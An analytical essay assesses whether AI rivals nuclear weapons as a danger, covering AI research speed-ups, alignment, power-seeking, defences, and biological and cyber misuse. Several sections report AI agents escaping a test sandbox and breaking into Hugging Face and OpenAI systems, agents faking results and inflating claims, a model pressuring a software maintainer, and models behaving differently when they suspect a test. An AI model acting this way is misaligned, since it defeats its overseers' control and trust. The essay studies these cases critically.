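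METR published such a measurement on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the statistical range as 1.5 to 2.8 and METR's own, wider range as 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research but called that share very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress but had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its view of the obstacles several times.

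Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it works inside them only as long as they let it. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs account for much of the speed-up, and he points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

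Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can do research on AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a better way of training a model. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing that method. Each could use 3,000 hours on specialised chips, had no internet access, and had to do the whole job, from having the idea to analysing the experiments.

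OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated the novelty of their work. Fable 5 described some of its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still did not match its result.

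A METR test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gave a similar result. METR had six models try to speed up a small training job that volunteers had already optimised for nearly two years. The two best models gained 1% and 1.5%, and the older ones gained nothing. Human contributors put in roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1%, while the models' runs had budgets of up to $10,000.

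Both tests used models that were no longer the newest by December, and on present trends such results can go out of date within months. The tests are decent evidence that AI could not run AI research alone in mid-2026. They are consistent with what Anthropic staff told METR, which was that researchers mostly used models as assistants.

#### The sceptics on progress

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that systems that learn statistical patterns would stay unreliable unless developers combined them with explicit symbolic reasoning. His forecast of AI's abilities has held up poorly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Marcus's defenders can fairly say that the proof relied on a computer checking every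 logical step, which is close to the combination he recommended. Epoch AI's findings also fit his complaint about reliability. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) Marcus warned that an unreliable system with enough access can do serious harm without being superintelligent, so his scepticism about AI's abilities isn't an argument that AI is safe.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to spread about as slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals, courts and banks will take a long time to trust AI with anything important. On this view, a high test score shows that a method works, but its effect on the world comes much later, which leaves time to correct mistakes.

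Hospitals and courts are slow to adopt AI, but the delay is much shorter inside the companies that build it, where most of the danger lies according to the control argument. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. The most serious loss of control so far also began inside OpenAI, during a test, and did not depend on customer adoption.

Forecasters who accept the trends still disagree on dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance at somewhat under 50% and warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. The evidence is strong enough to support the argument's "may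 soon", whether that means a few years or a decade, but too weak to support a particular year.

### Can anyone give an AI the right goals, and check?

Developers train a modern AI by automatically adjusting a very large set of numbers, over and over, so that the system's output scores better. They don't write its goals into it. This can go wrong in two ways. The score may not measure quite what the developers wanted, or the system may learn to pursue something that went along with a high score during training but doesn't in other situations. In both cases, the system's results look good until circumstances change.

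OpenAI ran into the first problem on a large scale in the summer of 2026. It had given its agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve, in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents got out and, in July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also got into OpenAI's own computers.

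OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. Either way, training had produced systems that broke limits set by their makers in pursuit of a high score, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI called the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

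The investigators, Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, saw only part of what happened. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been working unnoticed for two months, but that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The investigators did not catch Sol lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

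The episode is good evidence that developers cannot reliably keep a system's behaviour to what they intend. It is not evidence that the agents aimed at human extinction or would have caused it. They cheated to get marks in a test, which is far short of taking over a country.

Other cases suggest that the problem is general. In May 2026 METR reported 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, some faked results, and some tried to hide what they had done. The report gives no rate of misbehaviour. The four companies must have run agents an enormous number of times, so 44 known cases could mean that misbehaviour is rare or that the companies rarely detect it.

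#### Systems that suspect a test

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that an AI system's answers are an unreliable guide to what it will do. In a July 2026 test with internet access on and some safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a replay of the scenario in which the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately about the same attack, it often said that the attack would be harmful.

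Observing behaviour is therefore a better check than asking questions, but models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but also said more often that they were in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a safety evaluation in 96% of cases.

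The newer Claude models may be better behaved, or they may be better at spotting a test, and the institute's result is compatible with both. Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a similar problem. From 2009 the company sold cars whose software detected an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted, so regulators could measure the exhaust exactly during a test and still not know what the cars emitted on the road. The models' suspicion that they are being tested could also have an innocent explanation, because many tests are artificial and an accurate reader would notice.

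Narayanan and Kapoor expect these failures to show up while the stakes are low. They argue that a business won't let a system run anything vital until it has done well at smaller jobs, and that a system that takes instructions absurdly literally would fail at those. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. The OpenAI agents fit this account fairly well. They misbehaved in a test, people eventually found out, and OpenAI put more effort into safety work afterwards.

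But a trial on small jobs only helps if the system behaves there as it would on large ones. Ordinary trials will expose an incompetent system, because it can't hide its incompetence, but more of them won't solve the problem of a capable system that behaves better when it detects a trial. Evan Hubinger was talking about this harder case when he said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. On present evidence, the claim that nobody can reliably set and check a system's goals is the best supported of the four.

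### Why would it resist being stopped?

The argument that AI could escape human control rests on the idea that some things are useful for almost any purpose. This idea comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that Musk recommended in 2014. A system that is switched off cannot finish its work, and one with more money and computers can usually finish it better. So a capable system has reason to protect itself and acquire resources whether its task is to cure a disease or to win at chess. It does not need a dangerous purpose, such as the revenge or conquest people usually imagine.

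A small calculation shows why the exact goal matters so little. Suppose that a system can bring about any one of ten final situations, one of which follows if people switch it off and nine of which it can reach only by staying on. If its goal ranks the ten at random, the switched-off situation comes top one time in ten, so nine goals in ten favour staying on. With a thousand situations, 999 goals in a thousand do. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a more general version, that in many simple environments the best plan for most goals is one that keeps more options open.

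The calculation assumes that a system has randomly chosen goals and carries out the best possible plan for them. But developers can train a system to accept being switched off, and present systems are far from doing the best possible planning for any goal. The theorem shows what to expect of a very capable system if developers fail to train it to accept correction. It doesn't show how likely they are to fail.

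Yann LeCun, who thinks an AI doomsday much less likely than a nuclear war, disputes this argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans compete for status and power, they argued, because doing so helped our social ancestors. Machines have no such ancestry, so intelligence would not make them want to rule.

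LeCun and Zador are right about films in which robots decide to conquer the world, but their argument largely fails against Omohundro, who never assumed a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. Even without a fear of death, the robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off, provided it understood that this would stop it from getting the coffee.

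LeCun also argues that engineers can build in limits that the system must respect whatever its task, much as they learned to make jet engines reliable. That would remove the danger if it worked, but specifying limits that a very capable system will keep to in situations nobody foresaw is the same problem as giving it the right goals. His objection is therefore only as strong as the evidence that engineers can solve that problem, and events in the summer of 2026 did not help his case.

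In *The Book of Minds* (2022), the science writer Philip Ball argues that people should stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others. His argument should lower confidence that machines will have human ambitions. It should also lower confidence that a machine clever enough to prove theorems will share ordinary human decency, or will see that an instruction wasn't meant literally. An unfamiliar kind of mind might have no interest in power, but it might also acquire power in ways and for ends that people wouldn't predict.

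The behaviour of the OpenAI agents somewhat supports the idea that resources are useful for almost any goal. In pursuing a trivial aim, they gained access to computers and secret credentials, cooperated, and tried to hide their plans. As far as anyone knows, nobody had trained them to value any of those things for their own sake.

In the same records, agents wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm", and one wrote "We should obey collective" before it carried out an experiment that meant its own failure. This suggests that the agents didn't value self-preservation for its own sake, and so had no survival instinct, as LeCun says of machines. Omohundro's account allows for this, because it treats survival only as a means to a goal, and here an agent could serve the shared aim by giving up its own result.

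The agents' behaviour also fell far short of the loss of control that people fear. As far as METR reported, they didn't try to gain lasting power or to prevent OpenAI from shutting them down for good. It's hard to tell from one incident whether such behaviour is unlikely or whether systems with a larger aim and more time to work would go further. Companies are training agents to work longer and give up less easily, because persistent agents are more useful to customers.

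### Would human defences hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system may be cleverer than any person and still have no power. Their most practical objection is therefore that people don't need to be sure of a system's goals if they can limit what it does. People can restrict which computers it can reach, watch for odd behaviour, and install devices that cut it off automatically. Companies already use passwords and audits in roughly this way to control employees whose motives they can't see.

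OpenAI had such defences, and they failed for two months. This weakens the view that ordinary precautions are enough, because the company had more expertise and more reason to be careful than most organisations that will use AI agents. But the defences did not fail completely. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could investigate, tighten its security and slow some of its research. The agents could not stop it, so the company had lost track of them without permanently losing control.

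Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, found the incident much more alarming. She wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her judgement deserves some weight, since she had read the agents' messages. But nobody knows all the steps to a takeover, so the 50% is an impression, not a measurement. The difficult part may have been coordinating, which the agents did, or it may be everything that happens after people notice.

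A great deal would still have to happen for an AI that escaped human control to cause extinction. Large models run on specialised chips in data centres, which depend on people for electricity, cooling water and spare parts. A system that killed the engineers who run the power grid would soon lose power. Until machines can mine, build and repair without help, an AI that plans ahead has reason to keep many people alive. Killing everyone would also be hard because people live on every continent, many of them far from anything a computer controls.

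Those who fear extinction have two replies. Cotra expects that if AI systems get through a cycle of improving themselves, they will be able to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and overpower human civilisation. This danger is only as likely as such a rapid gain in ability. The other reply is that a system could gain control without fighting. It could earn money, hire people who don't know whom they work for, and become so useful that governments and companies hand it more and more decisions. People would still run the power stations, but they could no longer change what the system did. That outcome would require a smaller technical leap than Cotra's, and it would be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people still alive.

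An off switch also works only if someone is willing to use it. The fear of competitors that Coxon described would give a company a reason to keep a system running while it investigated a worrying sign, especially if customers relied on the system. Even if most of these delays were short, one could still matter.

Defences against AI also go out of date faster than defences against nuclear accidents. Engineers have had about eighty years to find faults in warheads and warning systems whose designs change slowly. A company can replace its best AI model within a few months, and precautions that contained the old one may not contain the new one. Cotra doubts there will be another warning as clear as the Hugging Face break-in before it is too late. The 44 earlier incidents are a reason to expect more warnings, unless more capable systems are better at avoiding detection.

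American law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary", and he wants Congress to make it compulsory. He has also asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. The power to shut down models would have been of little use during the two months when nobody knew what the agents were doing.

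## Does AI put mass killing within reach of more people?

Gates makes a second argument for the claim, that people will use AI to kill. This argument would hold even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because the material is so hard to make, but anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can run the model. If that model can help someone commit mass murder, that help is available to far more than nine governments. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees the speed of spread as the key difference between the two technologies, since AI models "spread cheaply once weights are released".

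Gates puts this danger ahead of losing control of AI. According to Mondo's *Stvorili su oružje za milijarde žrtava*, a Montenegrin news report, he told Klein that AI could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions of people. The report also quotes him directly as saying that nuclear weapons seem harmless by comparison, so the Danish headline may be closer to his own words than it looked.

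Makrehchi's point about copying is plainly true. It is much harder to show that somebody with a copy could kill millions.

### The barriers compared

A direct comparison between a bomb and an AI model is misleading because only the bomb kills people by itself. A murderer would use the model to help with some other means of killing, most plausibly an epidemic, so the table also has a column for epidemics.

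| Barrier | Nuclear bomb | AI model | Disease weapon made with a model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | A file, and computers to run it | Biological material and equipment, much of it with ordinary uses |
| Cost | Years of spending by a state | Very high to train, almost nothing to copy | Far less than a bomb, but enough for a working laboratory |
| Expertise | Large teams of specialists | Little, for the user | Practical skill that takes long practice |
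| Detection | Satellites can see the plants | A copy leaves little trace | The work can resemble ordinary research |
| Recall | The owner can dismantle it | The developer can shut its own service but cannot recall a released file | Nobody can recall a contagious disease |

The middle column makes AI look far harder to contain than a bomb, since almost nothing stops a released model from spreading. But an attacker still has to get past everything in the right-hand column, and a model helps mainly with expertise and can't supply a laboratory or manual skill.

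Expertise may be the most important barrier to making biological weapons. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accept that people can find many pathogens in nature or buy them for legitimate purposes, and that much of the equipment is easy to acquire. But they conclude that the skill to handle a pathogen throughout development is a greater barrier than getting the material. With nuclear weapons, the material is the harder part, so inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium. They have nothing equally useful to monitor in biology.

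The nearest equivalent is the checking that many companies that make DNA to order do on customers' requests. NDTV Profit's *Bill Gates Raises Alarm Over AI's Potential Role In Bioterrorism* reports that Microsoft researchers found gaps in the checking software in 2025 and called on suppliers to upgrade it.

How much control anyone keeps over a model depends on how its developer distributes it. When people use a model through a company's service, the company can refuse requests, keep records and cut off a customer. Gates wants governments to require such records, because an off switch would not stop a user the company has not noticed. None of this works once a developer has published the weights, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copy and the developer cannot see what they ask it.

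This explains why Gates keeps warning about open models. Pringle reports that in his January letter Gates said a non-government group using open-source AI to design a weapon was a greater risk than a natural pandemic. In November he told a Financial Times conference that the damage could be considerably worse than Covid, and again singled out open models that escape safeguards and monitoring, according to *Bill Gates*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

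### Why instructions are not enough

Much of the early alarm came from a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which undergraduates asked chatbots how to obtain a virus that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour they had a list of candidate viruses and an outline of how to proceed. Lentzos and colleagues object that anyone with above-average search skills could already find much, if not all, of this sort of information online, and argue that finding it was never the hard part.

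Accurate written instructions are not enough to make someone competent at laboratory work, just as a book is not enough to teach someone to fly a helicopter. Lentzos and colleagues point out that organisms are harder to work with than uranium, which behaves predictably, because they evolve and react to small differences in handling. Anyone trying to turn them into a weapon therefore faces a long period of trial and error. If it were simple, they argue, more states and terrorist groups would have managed it. They call the use of biological weapons "extremely rare", and the attacks by terrorists and cults that they know of were basic, such as one in which a cult contaminated salad bars with salmonella.

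The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, but it failed. It then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its failure with biological weapons supports Lentzos's view that skill is the obstacle. The case also shows that some groups want such weapons, and that a patient expert adviser might have been what Aum lacked.

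Unlike a book, a chatbot lets a novice whose experiment has failed describe what happened, send a photograph and ask what to try next. Lentzos and colleagues wrote in 2024 about models much weaker than today's. Researchers can test whether a chatbot can stand in for a human teacher at the laboratory bench.

### Two experiments with novices

Two studies published in February 2026 compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Both used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but their results were very different.

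Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on biology problems they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Experts had also answered four of the sets of questions, and novices with AI beat them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

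*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

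Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because people learn manual work best by watching somebody do it. As the weeks went on, the AI users grew less confident that the models were helping them.

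The two studies used largely the same models, so their results probably differ because they tested different tasks. AI made beginners much better at answering questions about biology but, at most, slightly better at laboratory work.

#### How much the laboratory trial can bear

The result is weaker evidence of "no effect" than the headline figures suggest. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, too few for the trial to reliably detect a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, Hong's team would have had only about a one in three chance of seeing a significant difference. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but the work was far harder than expected.

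They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI may have slightly hindered users, made no difference or helped them substantially. But a fourfold gain like the one in the computer study looks unlikely, at least for those models and users.

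Some of the trial's conditions made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong's team provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some steps and did not ask anyone to join the steps together. A real group would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete the whole process without attracting attention. Other conditions made success harder. The students had 160 hours, while a determined group might have years and could recruit somebody with training.

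The participants were also not very good at using AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never sent a model a picture of their work. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. More experienced users may get more out of the same model.

AI has improved since the trial, which is the main reason for caution about its result. The models of 2025 often gave wrong answers on one of the hardest tasks, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Developers now also make specialised biology models. OpenAI has limited one of them to vetted scientists, research institutes and government partners, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The result is the best public evidence of how much AI helped beginners in mid-2025, but it is weak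 evidence of how much the models of December 2026 would help a trained biologist.

### What the developers say about newer models

AI companies test their models for biological danger before release and publish some of the results. They first adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution. In July 2025 OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its new agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it decided to treat the agent as if it could, according to the company's *ChatGPT agent*. It did the same with GPT-5 a month later.

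Anthropic uses two thresholds to assess whether a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher, a conclusion it called a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

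Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the reasons in more detail. Specialists in biological defence worked with a version of the model that had no safeguards and scored its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means the help equals a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 means it equals a world-leading expert's. The specialists' median score was 2, which means the advice saves an expert "meaningful time". No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4.

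The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and dismissed practical obstacles until users challenged it. Users who knew the subject caught these errors more often, and those who didn't carried them into their plans. That is reassuring about lone amateurs but much less so about a team with a competent biologist, who can use the good advice and discard the rest.

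Another of Anthropic's tests is less reassuring. Five biologists, each working with somebody skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the judges could not reliably tell them from the others, and seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic concluded that generalists could largely make up for missing expertise on this task. However, the task was defensive and done on paper, and Hong's trial shows how much difficulty can remain after the work on paper is done.

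MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, urges the company to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and commission independent assessments. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) argues that two thresholds are too coarse, because companies already make many of their decisions between them. These requests are fair because Anthropic is assessing its own product, though a company that wanted to hide the danger would be unlikely to publish a verdict as uneasy as Anthropic's in June.

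Anthropic relies on safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the model it released in November, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply to Anthropic for access to the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.2. The safeguards also hinder genuine researchers, though the company says it cut the number of biology blocks by about 40% in this release without weakening the protection. In September, Anthropic estimated that such measures keep the risk "low, but still not negligible".

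Gates's statement that a small group can now design a new pathogen goes further than these findings. Anthropic thinks its models may help people make existing weapons but can't yet replace the experts needed for new ones. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, is also more cautious than Gates. He said in October that AI's effect on biological weapons was "not yet realised" but that this was the form of misuse to which he would "attach greatest weight", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He said many terrorists would have loved to have such weapons over the past 25 years but had not found them easy to get. McCallum has access to intelligence that Gates lacks, and he doesn't sell AI products.

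The difference offers little reassurance because it may not last. If open models continue to trail the best closed ones by months, they will soon be able to do whatever closed models can do, without the safeguards.

### Cyberattack, and whether defenders keep up

A cyberattack requires no laboratory. The weapon is code, so AI's gains in programming carry over directly. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections against misuse before the release.

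Models are also getting better at finding software flaws. Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 flaws that were already public. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, Help Net Security reports. A sharp rise in newly found flaws would not by itself mean that attackers were winning. If the number found each year doubled and attackers kept exploiting the same small share, the number of exploited flaws would also double, even though attackers had become no better at exploiting the average flaw.

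Defenders have advantages over attackers. They have the source code, they can run a new model on it before the public gets access, and a flaw they fix is gone. Anthropic also helps them by letting all its customers search source code for flaws while blocking requests to write attacks. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous model's discovery figures, so some bugs remained.

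Attackers have the advantage wherever repairs are slow. A browser updates itself within days, but a hospital may run a machine for 15 years on software that its maker no longer supports. Models also differ in which bugs they find. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, so a defender with an older model may leave openings for an attacker with a newer one. AI probably helps defence at least as much as attack at a well-staffed software company, but probably not at a small town's waterworks.

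Defence is harder in biology than in software. AI can speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, and the crop exercise suggests that it already helps people plan defences. But testing a vaccine takes months, and making and distributing billions of doses takes longer. An infection would spread for much of that time, and some people would refuse the vaccine. Spending in advance on surveillance, protective equipment and vaccine factories would also help against natural epidemics, which is a good reason to do it whatever one thinks of Gates's estimate.

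### Could any of this kill on a nuclear scale?

The companies' danger levels start far below the scale of a nuclear war. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the smallest nuclear war that Xia's team modelled, the weapons alone kill 27 million people. A model can therefore reach its company's highest danger level and still make possible far less destruction than a nuclear arsenal does.

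A cyberattack would have difficulty killing millions of people. It could cut off power and water and shut down hospitals, and people would die, but engineers would start repairs at once. The failure would have to cover a continent and last for months to kill on a nuclear scale. A cyberattack could also fool an early-warning system and set off a nuclear war, but then the deaths would come from nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons and armed drones don't multiply, so an attacker who wants ten times as many victims needs roughly ten times as many weapons, and therefore a factory or a stockpile that others may notice.

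A contagious disease needs no such stockpile because each victim can infect others. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people without anybody intending it. Contagion makes biology the only kind of misuse in which a small group could plausibly cause deaths on the scale of a nuclear war. But Gates said in September that it would be very hard to wipe out all of humanity, and Business Today's *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events causing ‘billion deaths’* notes that his figure described the potential scale of misuse and was not a forecast.

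A disease that spreads easily can be very destructive, but it would also reach the attackers' own families and supporters, which should put off every government and most terrorists. Deterrence does not work on the few people who would still use such a disease as a weapon. Unlike a state that launches a missile, a small group may have no territory to lose and may hope that nobody ever traces the outbreak to it.

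### What the argument supports

Models spread easily, which is good evidence for one of the five readings, that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. The nonproliferation regime that Gates praised in 2023 depends on counting something scarce, and published weights are not scarce. The argument is weaker for models that stay on a company's computers, because the company can monitor them and shut them off, as long as nobody steals the weights.

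The argument gives weaker support to the claim that AI would cause more expected deaths than nuclear weapons. Suppose that over ten years 100 groups try to start a deadly epidemic, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a success would kill 100 million people. The expected deaths are then one million. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, which is Hong's best estimate for beginners, they would rise to 1.4 million. If AI made it ten times as likely, they would reach 10 million, as many as from a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion. AI could also raise the number of groups that try. The number of groups, their chance of success and the death toll are all invented, and nobody has good estimates of them, so a person can accept everything Makrehchi says about copying and still think nuclear war is the larger danger.

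The argument also does not show that AI's worst case is worse than nuclear war's. The death tolls of the epidemics Gates describes would overlap with Xia's range for nuclear wars, from 255 million to more than five billion. Anyone who claims that AI could do worse than that has to rely on the argument that humans could lose control of it.

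## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

AI and nuclear weapons can be compared by the harm they could do, even though a nuclear weapon has one purpose and AI, like electricity, has uses in almost every industry. Some critics conclude from this difference that it makes no sense to rank the two, but people often compare unlike things by the harm they do. Cars and guns, for example, each kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year. That comparison is useful even though a car is not a weapon, but it doesn't settle whether to ban cars.

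A person can in principle rank AI and nuclear weapons by expected deaths, but the ranking depends on what they count as AI, which could mean anything from software that schedules hospital appointments to a superintelligence. It also depends on which technology they attribute deaths to when both would help to cause them.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The researchers she covers usually justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm. They also point out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian as well as military uses, and matter to the balance of power between states.

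Many of the lessons researchers draw from the nuclear case are warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and found that Soviet spying defeated its security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject any AI treaty that freezes one country's lead.

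Some researchers look to nuclear controls for methods to copy. Several proposals would have inspectors monitor the specialised chips that train AI models, as they now monitor uranium and plutonium. Proposals for domestic regulation borrow from nuclear power, where an operator has to show that it keeps certain risks below a set limit. That rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which is roughly the reverse of how most countries have treated AI.

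#### The differences

Besides noting that AI is a general-purpose technology, critics of the analogy cite other differences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists three from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built the bomb, while private companies are building AI. Bombs are physical objects that need large plants, while AI is digital. Nuclear weapons changed over decades, while AI may change before diplomats finish negotiating about it.

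Fujimoto and Benz illustrate why the physical difference matters. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell them apart from the outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so experts built a detector that measured the neutrons coming from each missile, and both governments could trust the reading. Nobody has an instrument that would let two hostile governments agree on what an AI model can do. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors could get around much of this problem by checking chips, which are physical. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and counting them does nothing about a model whose weights are already public.

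The difference between companies and states is less clear-cut than it sounds. A president can order an officer to lock up a warhead but must regulate an AI company, which has investors, customers and lawyers. Governments could still exert plenty of power over AI companies, because the companies need chips, electricity and permits.

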